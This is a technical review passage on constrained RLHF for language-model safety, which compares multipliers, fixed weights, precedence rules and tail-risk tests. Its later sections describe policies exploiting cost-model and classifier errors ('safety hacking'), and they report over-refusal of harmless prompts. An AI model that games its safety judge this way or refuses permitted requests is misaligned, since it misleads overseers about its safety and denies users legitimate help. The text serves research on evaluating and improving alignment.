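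Training on safety alone had less consistent results. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the safety-only model won 95.7% of the safety comparisons on the researchers' own benchmark, compared with 57.9% for the constrained version. With Qwen2-VL-7B on VLSBench, it won only 52.3%, less than the constrained version. An ideal policy trained only for safety should score at least as high on the safety reward as any other policy under the same limit on drift. The second result therefore reflects either imperfect training or a difference between the cost model's scores and GPT-4o's judgements.

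Single-objective training is the most extreme choice of weights, so it is easy to beat on balance between objectives. A more informative test compared fixed and adaptive multipliers on Qwen2-VL-7B from a range of initial values. With a fixed multiplier, the win rates peaked in the middle of the range, and extreme values produced gibberish. With an adaptive multiplier, both win rates stayed near 70% whatever the initial value. Ji and colleagues conclude that a fixed multiplier can hardly do well on both objectives unless the developer chooses it carefully. The test therefore shows that adapting the multiplier reduces tuning effort, but not whether it outperforms a carefully chosen fixed value.

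The adaptive version had its own setting to tune, an upper limit on the multiplier, without which training could collapse. In the reported run, the multiplier climbed quickly to this limit, stayed there while the cost fell, then oscillated and declined to zero.

That last stage shows that real training can be far from the theory. The multiplier was zero, so the final updates rewarded only helpfulness, yet the model stayed within its cost limit. Training for helpfulness alone from the start made the same model less safe on some benchmarks. The finished policy's safety therefore came at least partly from the penalties earlier in the run, and a developer could not reproduce it by copying the final multiplier into a fixed-weight sum.

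### When a fixed weight does as well

The standard objection to fixed weights, that the result depends heavily on a number chosen by hand, is sound. *SafeDojo* (2026), on training robot-control models, adds that a fixed penalty sets no safety boundary, so training can still favour high-reward behaviour that breaks the limit. This objection partly applies to multipliers too, because a limit on an average allows individual violations if other behaviour compensates for them.

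Some recent experiments suggest that a good fixed weight provides most of the benefit. Kancheti and colleagues, working on image questions, found that multipliers fixed at 1 produced nearly all the improvement in consistency, and that adapting them added less than one point of accuracy. Pandit and colleagues, who used a fixed penalty that applies only above the cost limit, found that a moderate weight was enough to keep safety high.

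*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the multiplier better than most, though on simulated control tasks and not on language. The researchers ran the same trained network with an adaptive multiplier and with a fixed one chosen on the training tasks, so nothing else differed:

| Task | Fall in violation rate with the adaptive multiplier | Complication |
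|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1.0 percentage point | – |
| HalfCheetah | 2.2 points | The fixed value was so low that it had almost no effect |
| CarGoal | 2.3 points | Average reward fell too |

Only the gain on DarkRoom looks like a clear advantage over a reasonable fixed value, and it is small. On another task, Ant, the adaptive multiplier raised the cost.

Other results favour the constraint. In the driving experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the best fixed weights scored well below both GRPO methods with multipliers. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that constrained methods did better than PPO with tuned weights, though they chose thresholds to prevent over-optimisation rather than to enforce safety.

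The pattern fits the theory reasonably well. Adapting the weight adds little when the right value is near a natural choice such as 1, or when the researchers have already searched for it. An adaptive multiplier saves training runs, and sometimes finds a better policy, when the developer does not know the right weight or when it changes during training. A direct test would be to fix the multiplier at the value it settles on in a constrained run, then train again from the beginning with the same KL penalty. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues report such a run.

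Developers can also fit the weights to examples instead of searching for them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) uses AI feedback to score completions against written rules, then fits the weights that combine the scores so that the final reward ranks completions correctly. A developer who knows which of two responses is better can use this method without knowing how much of one score to trade for another. But ranking each pair correctly does not determine how often the trained model will break a rule.

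### Llama 2's switch between two rewards

Some developers avoid both weights and multipliers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes training with separate safety and helpfulness models whose scores lie between 0 and 1. For each response, PPO used only one of the two:

$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_{\text{safety}}(x,y)&\text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or }R_{\text{safety}}(x,y)<0.15\\R_{\text{help}}(x,y)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

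The training code then put the chosen scores on a common scale and subtracted the usual KL penalty. The formula switches between scores and contains no weights, although Dai and colleagues describe the approach as a manual adjustment of weights.

On an ordinary prompt, an unsafe response can score at most 0.15, so it ranks below any acceptable response whose helpfulness score is higher than 0.15. Making an acceptable response even safer does not raise its score. This resembles a minimum safety level, but it applies to each response rather than to the average, so a very safe answer cannot make up for a dangerous one.

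The switch has two weaknesses. First, helpfulness has no effect on the reward when a prompt is tagged as risky, so a curt refusal earns the same reward as a useful answer with the same safety score. Second, the cut-off of 0.15 applies to the classifier's score, not to a rate of harm. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below the cut-off were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. If the detection rate is the same on untagged prompts, the other 45% of unsafe responses would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone.

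### Rewards that depend on another reward

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, study a more general rule, in which one reward is zero unless another reaches a threshold. They came to it after finding that fixed weights had surprisingly little effect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

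A small calculation suggests why. Suppose that a short attempt solves a hard problem 10% of the time and a long one 30% of the time. With a weight $w$ on length, the sum gives the short attempt an average of $0.1+w$ and the long one 0.3. If the length reward counts only for correct answers, the short attempt averages $0.1(1+w)$:

| Weight on length | Short attempt, sum | Short attempt, conditional | Long attempt, either |
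|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.30 |

The summed reward favours the short attempt at all three weights, although that attempt is wrong nine times out of ten, because the length point is certain and the correctness point is not. The conditional reward always favours the long attempt.

Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in training. They compared ordinary GRPO with their own method, GDPO, which standardises each reward separately within the group and then rescales the total across the batch. On AIME the results were as follows:

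| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When the rewards were summed, both methods shortened the answers drastically and lost accuracy. The conditional reward recovered accuracy by allowing more long answers, and with GDPO the model was more accurate than before training. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect with the conditional reward.

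However, this method does not let a developer set the 12.3% directly. A developer who can accept 5% overlong answers would have to try other weights, whereas with a constraint they could specify 5%. The comparison also does not include a version with a multiplier, and programs checked both rewards. It is therefore good evidence that the weights in a sum can be poor controls, but weaker evidence about what would best replace them in RLHF.

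### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI used another form of precedence for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, wanted to replace training that taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. Such models could refuse a suspiciously worded question and then answer the same question in full when the wording sounded innocent. In *safe-completion* training, each response to a safety-related prompt receives the reward

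$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has $s=0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative, so a model can still earn a good reward when it should not answer directly.

Suppose someone asks a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses. A bare refusal might have $h=0.2$ and $s=1$, a general overview $h=0.7$ and $s=1$, and a detailed answer $h=1$ and $s=0.5$. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, so the overview scores highest. But this depends on the detailed answer's safety score. If the grader considers that answer a minor violation with $s=0.8$, its reward rises to 0.8, which is higher than the overview's.

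Safety therefore has absolute precedence only at $s=0$. When $s>0$, the product trades safety off against helpfulness and ranks responses in the same order as $\ln h+\ln s$, which gives the logarithms of the two scores equal, fixed weights. The formula sets no safety threshold that the finished model must meet, although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within the limits of the safety policy.

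They tested the method in a controlled pair of models with a setup like that of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and compared GPT-5 with its predecessor o3. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Safe responses | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
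| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, helpfulness improved most, and the share of clearly unsafe responses fell by a third. In an automated evaluation on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, safety improved on questions with unclear intent but declined slightly on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. The researchers attribute that decline to less severe failures.

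The controlled pair gives better evidence than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. But both comparisons use refusal training as the baseline. Yuan and colleagues cite Safe RLHF as another way to balance the objectives, but they don't test against it. They also changed the supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal with alternatives, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from multiplying the two scores.

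### Requirements, costs and failures

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the policy, which *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* criticises as expensive in memory and computation. Much of that expense comes from measuring the objectives separately, so a fixed-weight sum of learned rewards shares it. The approaches differ more in how many runs they need and in what happens when the developer changes the requirement:

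| Approach | What the developer supplies | If the requirement changes | Models and compute | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward from overall preferences | Instructions to annotators and one preference per pair | Collect new labels, then retrain the reward model and the policy | One reward model and the policy; usually one run | The balance depends on annotators' unstated trade-offs |
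| Fixed-weight sum | A score for each objective and a weight for each | Guess new weights and retrain, perhaps several times | One scorer per objective and the policy; one run for each set of weights | The weights have little effect, or far too much |
| Precedence rule | A score for each objective, and a cut-off or formula | Change the rule or the grading policy, retrain, and measure the result | One scorer per objective and the policy; further runs if the rule needs tuning | Scoring errors near the cut-off, and no control over the final rate of violations |
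| Constrained RLHF | A score with a meaningful zero point for each enforced objective, and a threshold | Change the threshold and retrain, or recalculate the multiplier if the model stays frozen | One scorer per objective and the policy; PPO also needs a value model for each; ideally one run | Oscillation, unattainable thresholds, and averages that hide serious violations |

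## Checking that the enforced objectives are met

When a run ends with its constraint satisfied, the developer knows only that one reward model gives the policy an average score above the threshold on one set of prompts. Latham and Moharrami note in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that such a guarantee does not cover individual prompts, individual responses or a changed mix of prompts. The enforced reward model can also be wrong, and any finite sample of responses gives only an estimate of the average.

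### Averages that hide bad responses

Suppose 95% of a policy's responses have a shifted safety score of 0.5 and the other 5% score −9. The average is

$$0.95\times0.5+0.05\times(-9)=0.025$$

so the policy meets the constraint, although one response in twenty falls far below the threshold.

The average limits how common such failures can be only if the scores have a ceiling. If no shifted score exceeds $M$, a policy that meets the constraint can score $-s$ or lower on at most $M/(M+s)$ of its responses. With a ceiling of 0.5 and failures at −9, the limit is 5.3%, so the example is close to the worst case. If some responses could score 9, the limit would be 50%.

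Dai and colleagues replaced their original limit on the cost of every response with a limit on the average cost, and Peng and colleagues measured how often a model that meets the average limit still gives harmful responses. On PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the Safe RLHF model trained from Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit of zero, yet 9.4% of its responses had a cost above zero. When Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Llama-3.2-3B, the average cost was −6.92 and 23.3% of responses had a cost above zero.

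A developer can limit the share of failures directly. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, do this for supervised fine-tuning. They start with a set of safe answers and measure how far fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of each one. If $\Delta_i$ is the drop for answer $i$, at most a share $\alpha$ of the answers may drop by more than $\tau$. Counting failures gives training no useful gradient, so they replace the count with a ramp:

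$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{1+k(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\}\;\le\;\alpha$$

The ramp is never lower than the yes/no count, so a model that meets this limit also keeps its share of failures below $\alpha$. The main experiments used $\tau=0.1$, a slope of $k=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$. With these values the ramp simplifies to $\max\{10\Delta_i,0\}$, so the average positive drop must be at most 0.005. Answers that became more likely count as zero, so they cannot offset the others. Peng and colleagues' rectified cost works the same way.

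The ramp is stricter than the stated aim. If 4% of the answers drop by 0.2 and the rest stay the same, the share of failures is within the 5% allowance, but the ramp averages 0.08, so the model fails.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the full range of a policy's costs with that of the reference policy. They call their method RAD, for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance. It uses *quantiles*. The quantile $Q(0.95)$, for example, is the cost that 95% of responses do not exceed. The trained policy is safer in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance* if its cost is no higher at any quantile:

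$$Q_\pi(q)\le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\quad\text{for every }q\text{ between 0 and 1}$$

In the example above, 95% of responses have a cost of −0.5 and the rest have a cost of 9. The policy's average cost is much lower than that of a reference policy whose responses all have a cost of 1, but it fails the dominance requirement because its worst responses have a cost of 9.

Dominance also controls a family of summary numbers called *spectral risk measures*. Each is a weighted average of the quantiles,

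$$\rho_w(C)=\int_0^1 w(q)\,Q_C(q)\,dq$$

where the weights are non-negative, integrate to 1 and never fall as the cost rises. In the example, different weights give very different results:

| Weighting | Risk in the example |
|---|---|
| All quantiles equally (the mean) | −0.025 |
| In proportion to $q$ | 0.43 |
| Only the worst 10% | 4.25 |
| Only the worst 5% | 9 |

Only the mean is below a limit of zero. The last two rows are examples of *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If one policy's costs are no higher than another's at every quantile, its risk is no higher on any of these measures.

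Full dominance is hard to train for, so RAD uses a looser requirement:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\}\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

This adds up the improvements over the reference policy and requires a total of at least $\kappa$. A multiplier enforces it during training.

The looser version ignores the quantiles at which the trained policy is worse. Suppose every response from the reference policy costs 0, while half of the trained policy's responses cost −20 and half cost 20. With equal weights, the total improvement is 10, which meets the requirement for $\kappa=10$ even though the average cost has not changed and half of the responses are more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the risk falls by at least $\kappa$ minus the total deterioration, and they expect the deterioration to approach zero as training converges. This is plausible for a policy that starts as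 a copy of the reference, but a developer would need to check that it happens.

Dominance also pools responses to all prompts, so a policy that became more dangerous on medical questions and correspondingly safer on gardening questions could have the same distribution of costs as before.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings. They set $\kappa=10$ and compared the results with Safe RLHF under a matching limit of −10 on average cost. The cost model rated 93% of the Safe RLHF model's responses safe, up from 55% before either kind of safety training.

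| Weighting in RAD | Safe responses | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% | Similar |
| A single quantile | 88% | 39.6% / 31.8% | Lower |
| Worst outcomes only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% | Lower |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% / 28.9% | Lower |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% / 25.5% | Similar |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% / 20.7% | Similar |
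| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% / 19.9% | Similar |

The Wang, power and exponential weightings all give more weight to higher costs, but their curves have different shapes. HarmBench is a set of adversarial prompts that were not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful, and when it chose neither, the comparison was a tie.

The researchers conclude that RAD produces more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but only five of the seven weightings did so. Equal weighting did no better than Safe RLHF, which is unsurprising because it mainly controls the average. CVaR produced the highest share of safe responses, but it lowered helpfulness and had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF. The power and exponential weightings gave the best combination of safety and helpfulness, raising the share of safe responses by about 3 points over Safe RLHF with no clear loss of helpfulness.

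These gains are small, and the helpfulness and safety scores come from the same reward and cost models used in training. HarmBench is a more independent test, but its judge, GPT-4o-mini, seemed to merge harmlessness with helpfulness in the LARA experiments.

### A test that can reject the model

A developer also has to allow for sampling error. Suppose 1,000 held-out responses match the example exactly, with 950 scores of 0.5 and 50 of −9. Their standard deviation is 2.07, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the average is

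$$0.025-1.65\times\frac{2.07}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx-0.08$$

The sample average is above zero, but the true average could still be below zero, so the model fails the test. With the same proportions, the developer would need about 18,600 responses for the bound to reach zero.

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, makes a test like this part of training. It first sets aside some of the prompts. On the rest, it trains the policy under a pessimistic limit,

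$$\text{average cost}+K\times\text{standard deviation of cost}\;\le\;\tau$$

The factor $K$ depends on the batch size, the number of held-out prompts and the required confidence. The researchers make it several times larger than a single test would need, because repeated updates on the same prompts can make a policy look safer than it is. After training, they calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost for the held-out prompts. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model or try again.

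The standard deviation also affects what the policy learns. If two policies have the same average cost, training favours the one whose costs vary less. The policy update formula also implies that once a response is more than $1/K$ standard deviations *safer* than average, making it even safer increases its penalty, because the wider spread adds more to the penalty than the lower average removes.

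The researchers prove that the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most $\delta$. The probability that a *returned* model breaks the limit can be higher, because if every candidate were slightly over the limit, up to a share $\delta$ would pass and every returned model would be in breach. Testing several candidates also raises the risk. With $\delta=10\%$ and five independent candidates that all break the limit, the chance that at least one passes can reach 41%. Testing each at $\delta=2\%$ keeps this chance below 10%, provided the developer doesn't use one test's results to design the next candidate and then test it on the same prompts.

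The experiments covered Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. According to the cost model, at least 97% of the responses from each HC-RLHF model were safe. When the HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF responses were both safe, the reward model preferred the HC-RLHF response 70% of the time for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4 compared the two Llama models on 100 test prompts:

| | HC-RLHF preferred | Tie | Safe RLHF preferred |
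|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

A stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable value of helpfulness minus the KL penalty. The higher helpfulness is therefore probably due to differences in how well the two runs trained, or to a larger drift from the reference policy.

To test the guarantee, the researchers ran the method 30 times on the smallest model with $\delta=10\%$, and no returned model broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen about 4% of the time. But every candidate passed the held-out test, so the experiment does not show that the test can reject a bad one. In a second experiment, they trained Llama once at each of five limits from 0 to −12 and held out 4,000 examples. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

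The statistical test is less reliable when failures are very rare and very severe. If one response in 1,000 scores −600 and all the others score 0.5, the true average is −0.1, but a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. In that case, every score in the sample is 0.5, the standard deviation is zero and the model passes. The paper offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It avoids this problem if the developer knows the full range of possible scores, but it needs a wider margin. In the earlier example with failures at −9, the margin grows from 0.11 to 0.37.

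HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, so its cost limit doesn't correspond to a fixed level of safety. People still have to judge whether a model that meets the limit is safe.

### Harm that the enforced reward model misses

Optimisation exploits errors in an enforced reward model just as it does in any other. Consider a policy that can refuse a dangerous request, give a harmful answer that the safety classifier catches, or give one that the classifier misses. Both harmful answers score 3 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness, $\beta$ is 1, and the constraint allows the classifier to flag at most 2% of responses. The closed-form policy then gives these shares:

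| Policy | Refusals | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| Best without a constraint | 4.6% | 93.6% | 1.9% |
| Best with the 2% limit | 69.5% | 2.0% | 28.5% |

The measured violation rate is exactly 2%, but the true rate is 30.5%. Constrained training greatly reduces total harm here, yet it also makes harmful answers that the classifier misses 15 times as common as without the constraint. A higher multiplier would not help, because the classifier gives these answers the same score as refusals.

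*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this kind of failure, which it calls *safety hacking*, in response selection instead of training. A model writes $N$ responses, a learned filter removes those that look unsafe, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. If the highest-scoring responses that pass the filter are mostly unsafe, a larger $N$ makes an unsafe choice more likely, even when the filter rarely errs.

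The test used 714 adversarial prompts and up to 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and a separate HarmBench classifier judged whether the chosen response was really unsafe. With the helpfulness model from the Safe RLHF project, the share of chosen responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one response to 13.4% with 256. With a reward model from Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The responses and the filter were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the two models ranked the responses.

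The Safe RLHF reward model scores only helpfulness, so it is unlikely to penalise a harmful answer that the filter has missed. This may explain the difference. If so, separating the objectives makes errors in the safety model more serious.

Staying close to the reference policy limits the damage. Wachi and colleagues prove that if a share $\kappa$ of the reference policy's accepted responses is unsafe, the share under any other policy that produces only accepted responses is at most

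$$\kappa+\sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far that policy has moved from the reference policy's accepted responses. With $\kappa=1\%$ and $\chi^2=1$, the limit is about 11%. Limiting the drift cannot bring the share to zero, because the filter has already let the unsafe responses through.

The results of Peng and colleagues show why a second judge is important. RePO is their method with the rectified cost, and SACPO trains on preference pairs in two stages. All three methods started from Alpaca-7B:

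| Model | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

GPT-4 judged responses to a different set of prompts, which was probably harder, since Alpaca-7B also did worse on it. The lower percentages therefore do not measure the cost model's error. The change in ranking is more informative. Safe RLHF beats SACPO according to the cost model but loses to it according to GPT-4. This could be because Safe RLHF, which optimises a cost model directly, partly learned to exploit that model's errors, though the change of prompts could also be responsible. RePO ranked first with both judges, so the benefit of penalising individual responses does not depend on the cost model's scores.

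Human reviewers find errors that even a better classifier makes. Pandit and colleagues had experts check responses that their own classifier had labelled safe. The experts found 56 unsafe responses among 898 from the policy trained against the classifier (6.2%), and 72 among 786 from the Safe RLHF model, which was not trained against it (9.2%). This comparison gives no sign that training against the classifier made its misses more common, but a developer relying on the classifier alone would have overlooked all 56 unsafe responses from the first policy.

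A second judge is most useful if it is trained on different data and starts from a different base model, because two judges trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes.

### Refusing harmless requests

The helpfulness objective discourages a policy from meeting its safety minimum by refusing requests needlessly, but the effect is weak for types of prompt that are rare in training. If harmless questions about poisons make up one prompt in 1,000, refusing all of them hardly changes average helpfulness.

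Two recent papers on safety training, neither of which tests constrained RLHF, treat this as a continuing problem. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) notes that existing methods often make models safer against malicious prompts but less helpful on harmless ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It counts refusing harmless questions as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its training reward without doing the task properly.

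Pandit and colleagues provide some direct evidence from 7-billion-parameter models. Human judges checked responses to XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words:

| Model | Harmless prompts wrongly refused, out of 250 | Harmful prompts wrongly answered, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 29 | 21 |
| Pandit and colleagues' model | 25 | 9 |

Over-refusal was noticeable but not extreme, and the safer model did not refuse more often. A developer who finds the rate too high can make it another enforced objective by counting refusals on harmless prompts and giving that count its own limit and multiplier.

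### Prompts and settings that change

HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that prompts after deployment come from the same distribution as those in training. The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. In the opening example, suppose all the failures come from one kind of request, which makes up 5% of the prompts. If that share rises above 5.3%, the average falls below the threshold, even though the policy has not changed.

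Attackers can focus on the kind of request that the model handles badly, and they can repeat it. If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed 64% of the time. A test of resistance to attack should therefore count the prompts on which at least one of several attempts succeeds.

Results on adversarial prompts are mixed. In the RAD experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged Safe RLHF less harmful than the fine-tuned starting model on 68.1% of HarmBench prompts and more harmful on 11.5%, so the improvement partly extended to unfamiliar attacks. But the Safe RLHF model did poorly on Pandit and colleagues' jailbreak prompts, which showed that the improvement was far from enough to withstand deliberate attack.

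How a model generates text can also change the result. Dai and colleagues plotted rewards and costs for responses produced by greedy search, which always takes the most probable next token, but the constraint applies to responses sampled at random. Suppose a model can give only two one-word answers to every prompt, and the unsafe one has a 30% probability. Greedy search would never produce the unsafe answer, but random sampling would produce it 30% of the time.

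Later training can also undo the result. Entesari and Fazlyab point out that fine-tuning a safe model for a new task can make it less safe, even when the new data are harmless.

### A checklist

Cheaper checks come first, so that a model that fails them does not take up reviewers' time.

1. Before training, set aside test prompts, including separate sets of harmless and adversarial ones. Write down the thresholds, the confidence level, how many candidates you will test and what you will do if none passes.
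2. Ask people to label a few hundred responses as acceptable or not, and check that the threshold on the enforced reward model separates the two groups. Include responses from the trained policy, since its errors may differ from those of the reference policy.
3. Generate responses to the held-out prompts with the settings you will use after release. Calculate a lower confidence bound on each enforced average, and reject the model if any bound is below its threshold.
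4. Look at the worst 5% of scores, overall and for each category of prompt, and compare them with the reference policy's. Count severe failures separately. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is below 1%, you need 299 independent responses without one; for 0.1%, you need 2,995.
5. Score the same responses with a judge that played no part in training. Then have people review a random sample of the responses that the enforced reward model passed, along with those on which the two judges disagree.
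6. Measure refusals on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and compare the rate with the reference policy's.
7. Have people attack the model with new methods and repeated attempts. If you add the successful attacks to the training data, keep others back for the next test.
8. Repeat the checks from step 2 after any further training, and from step 3 after a change to the system prompt or sampling settings. Use fresh prompts if earlier results influenced the change.
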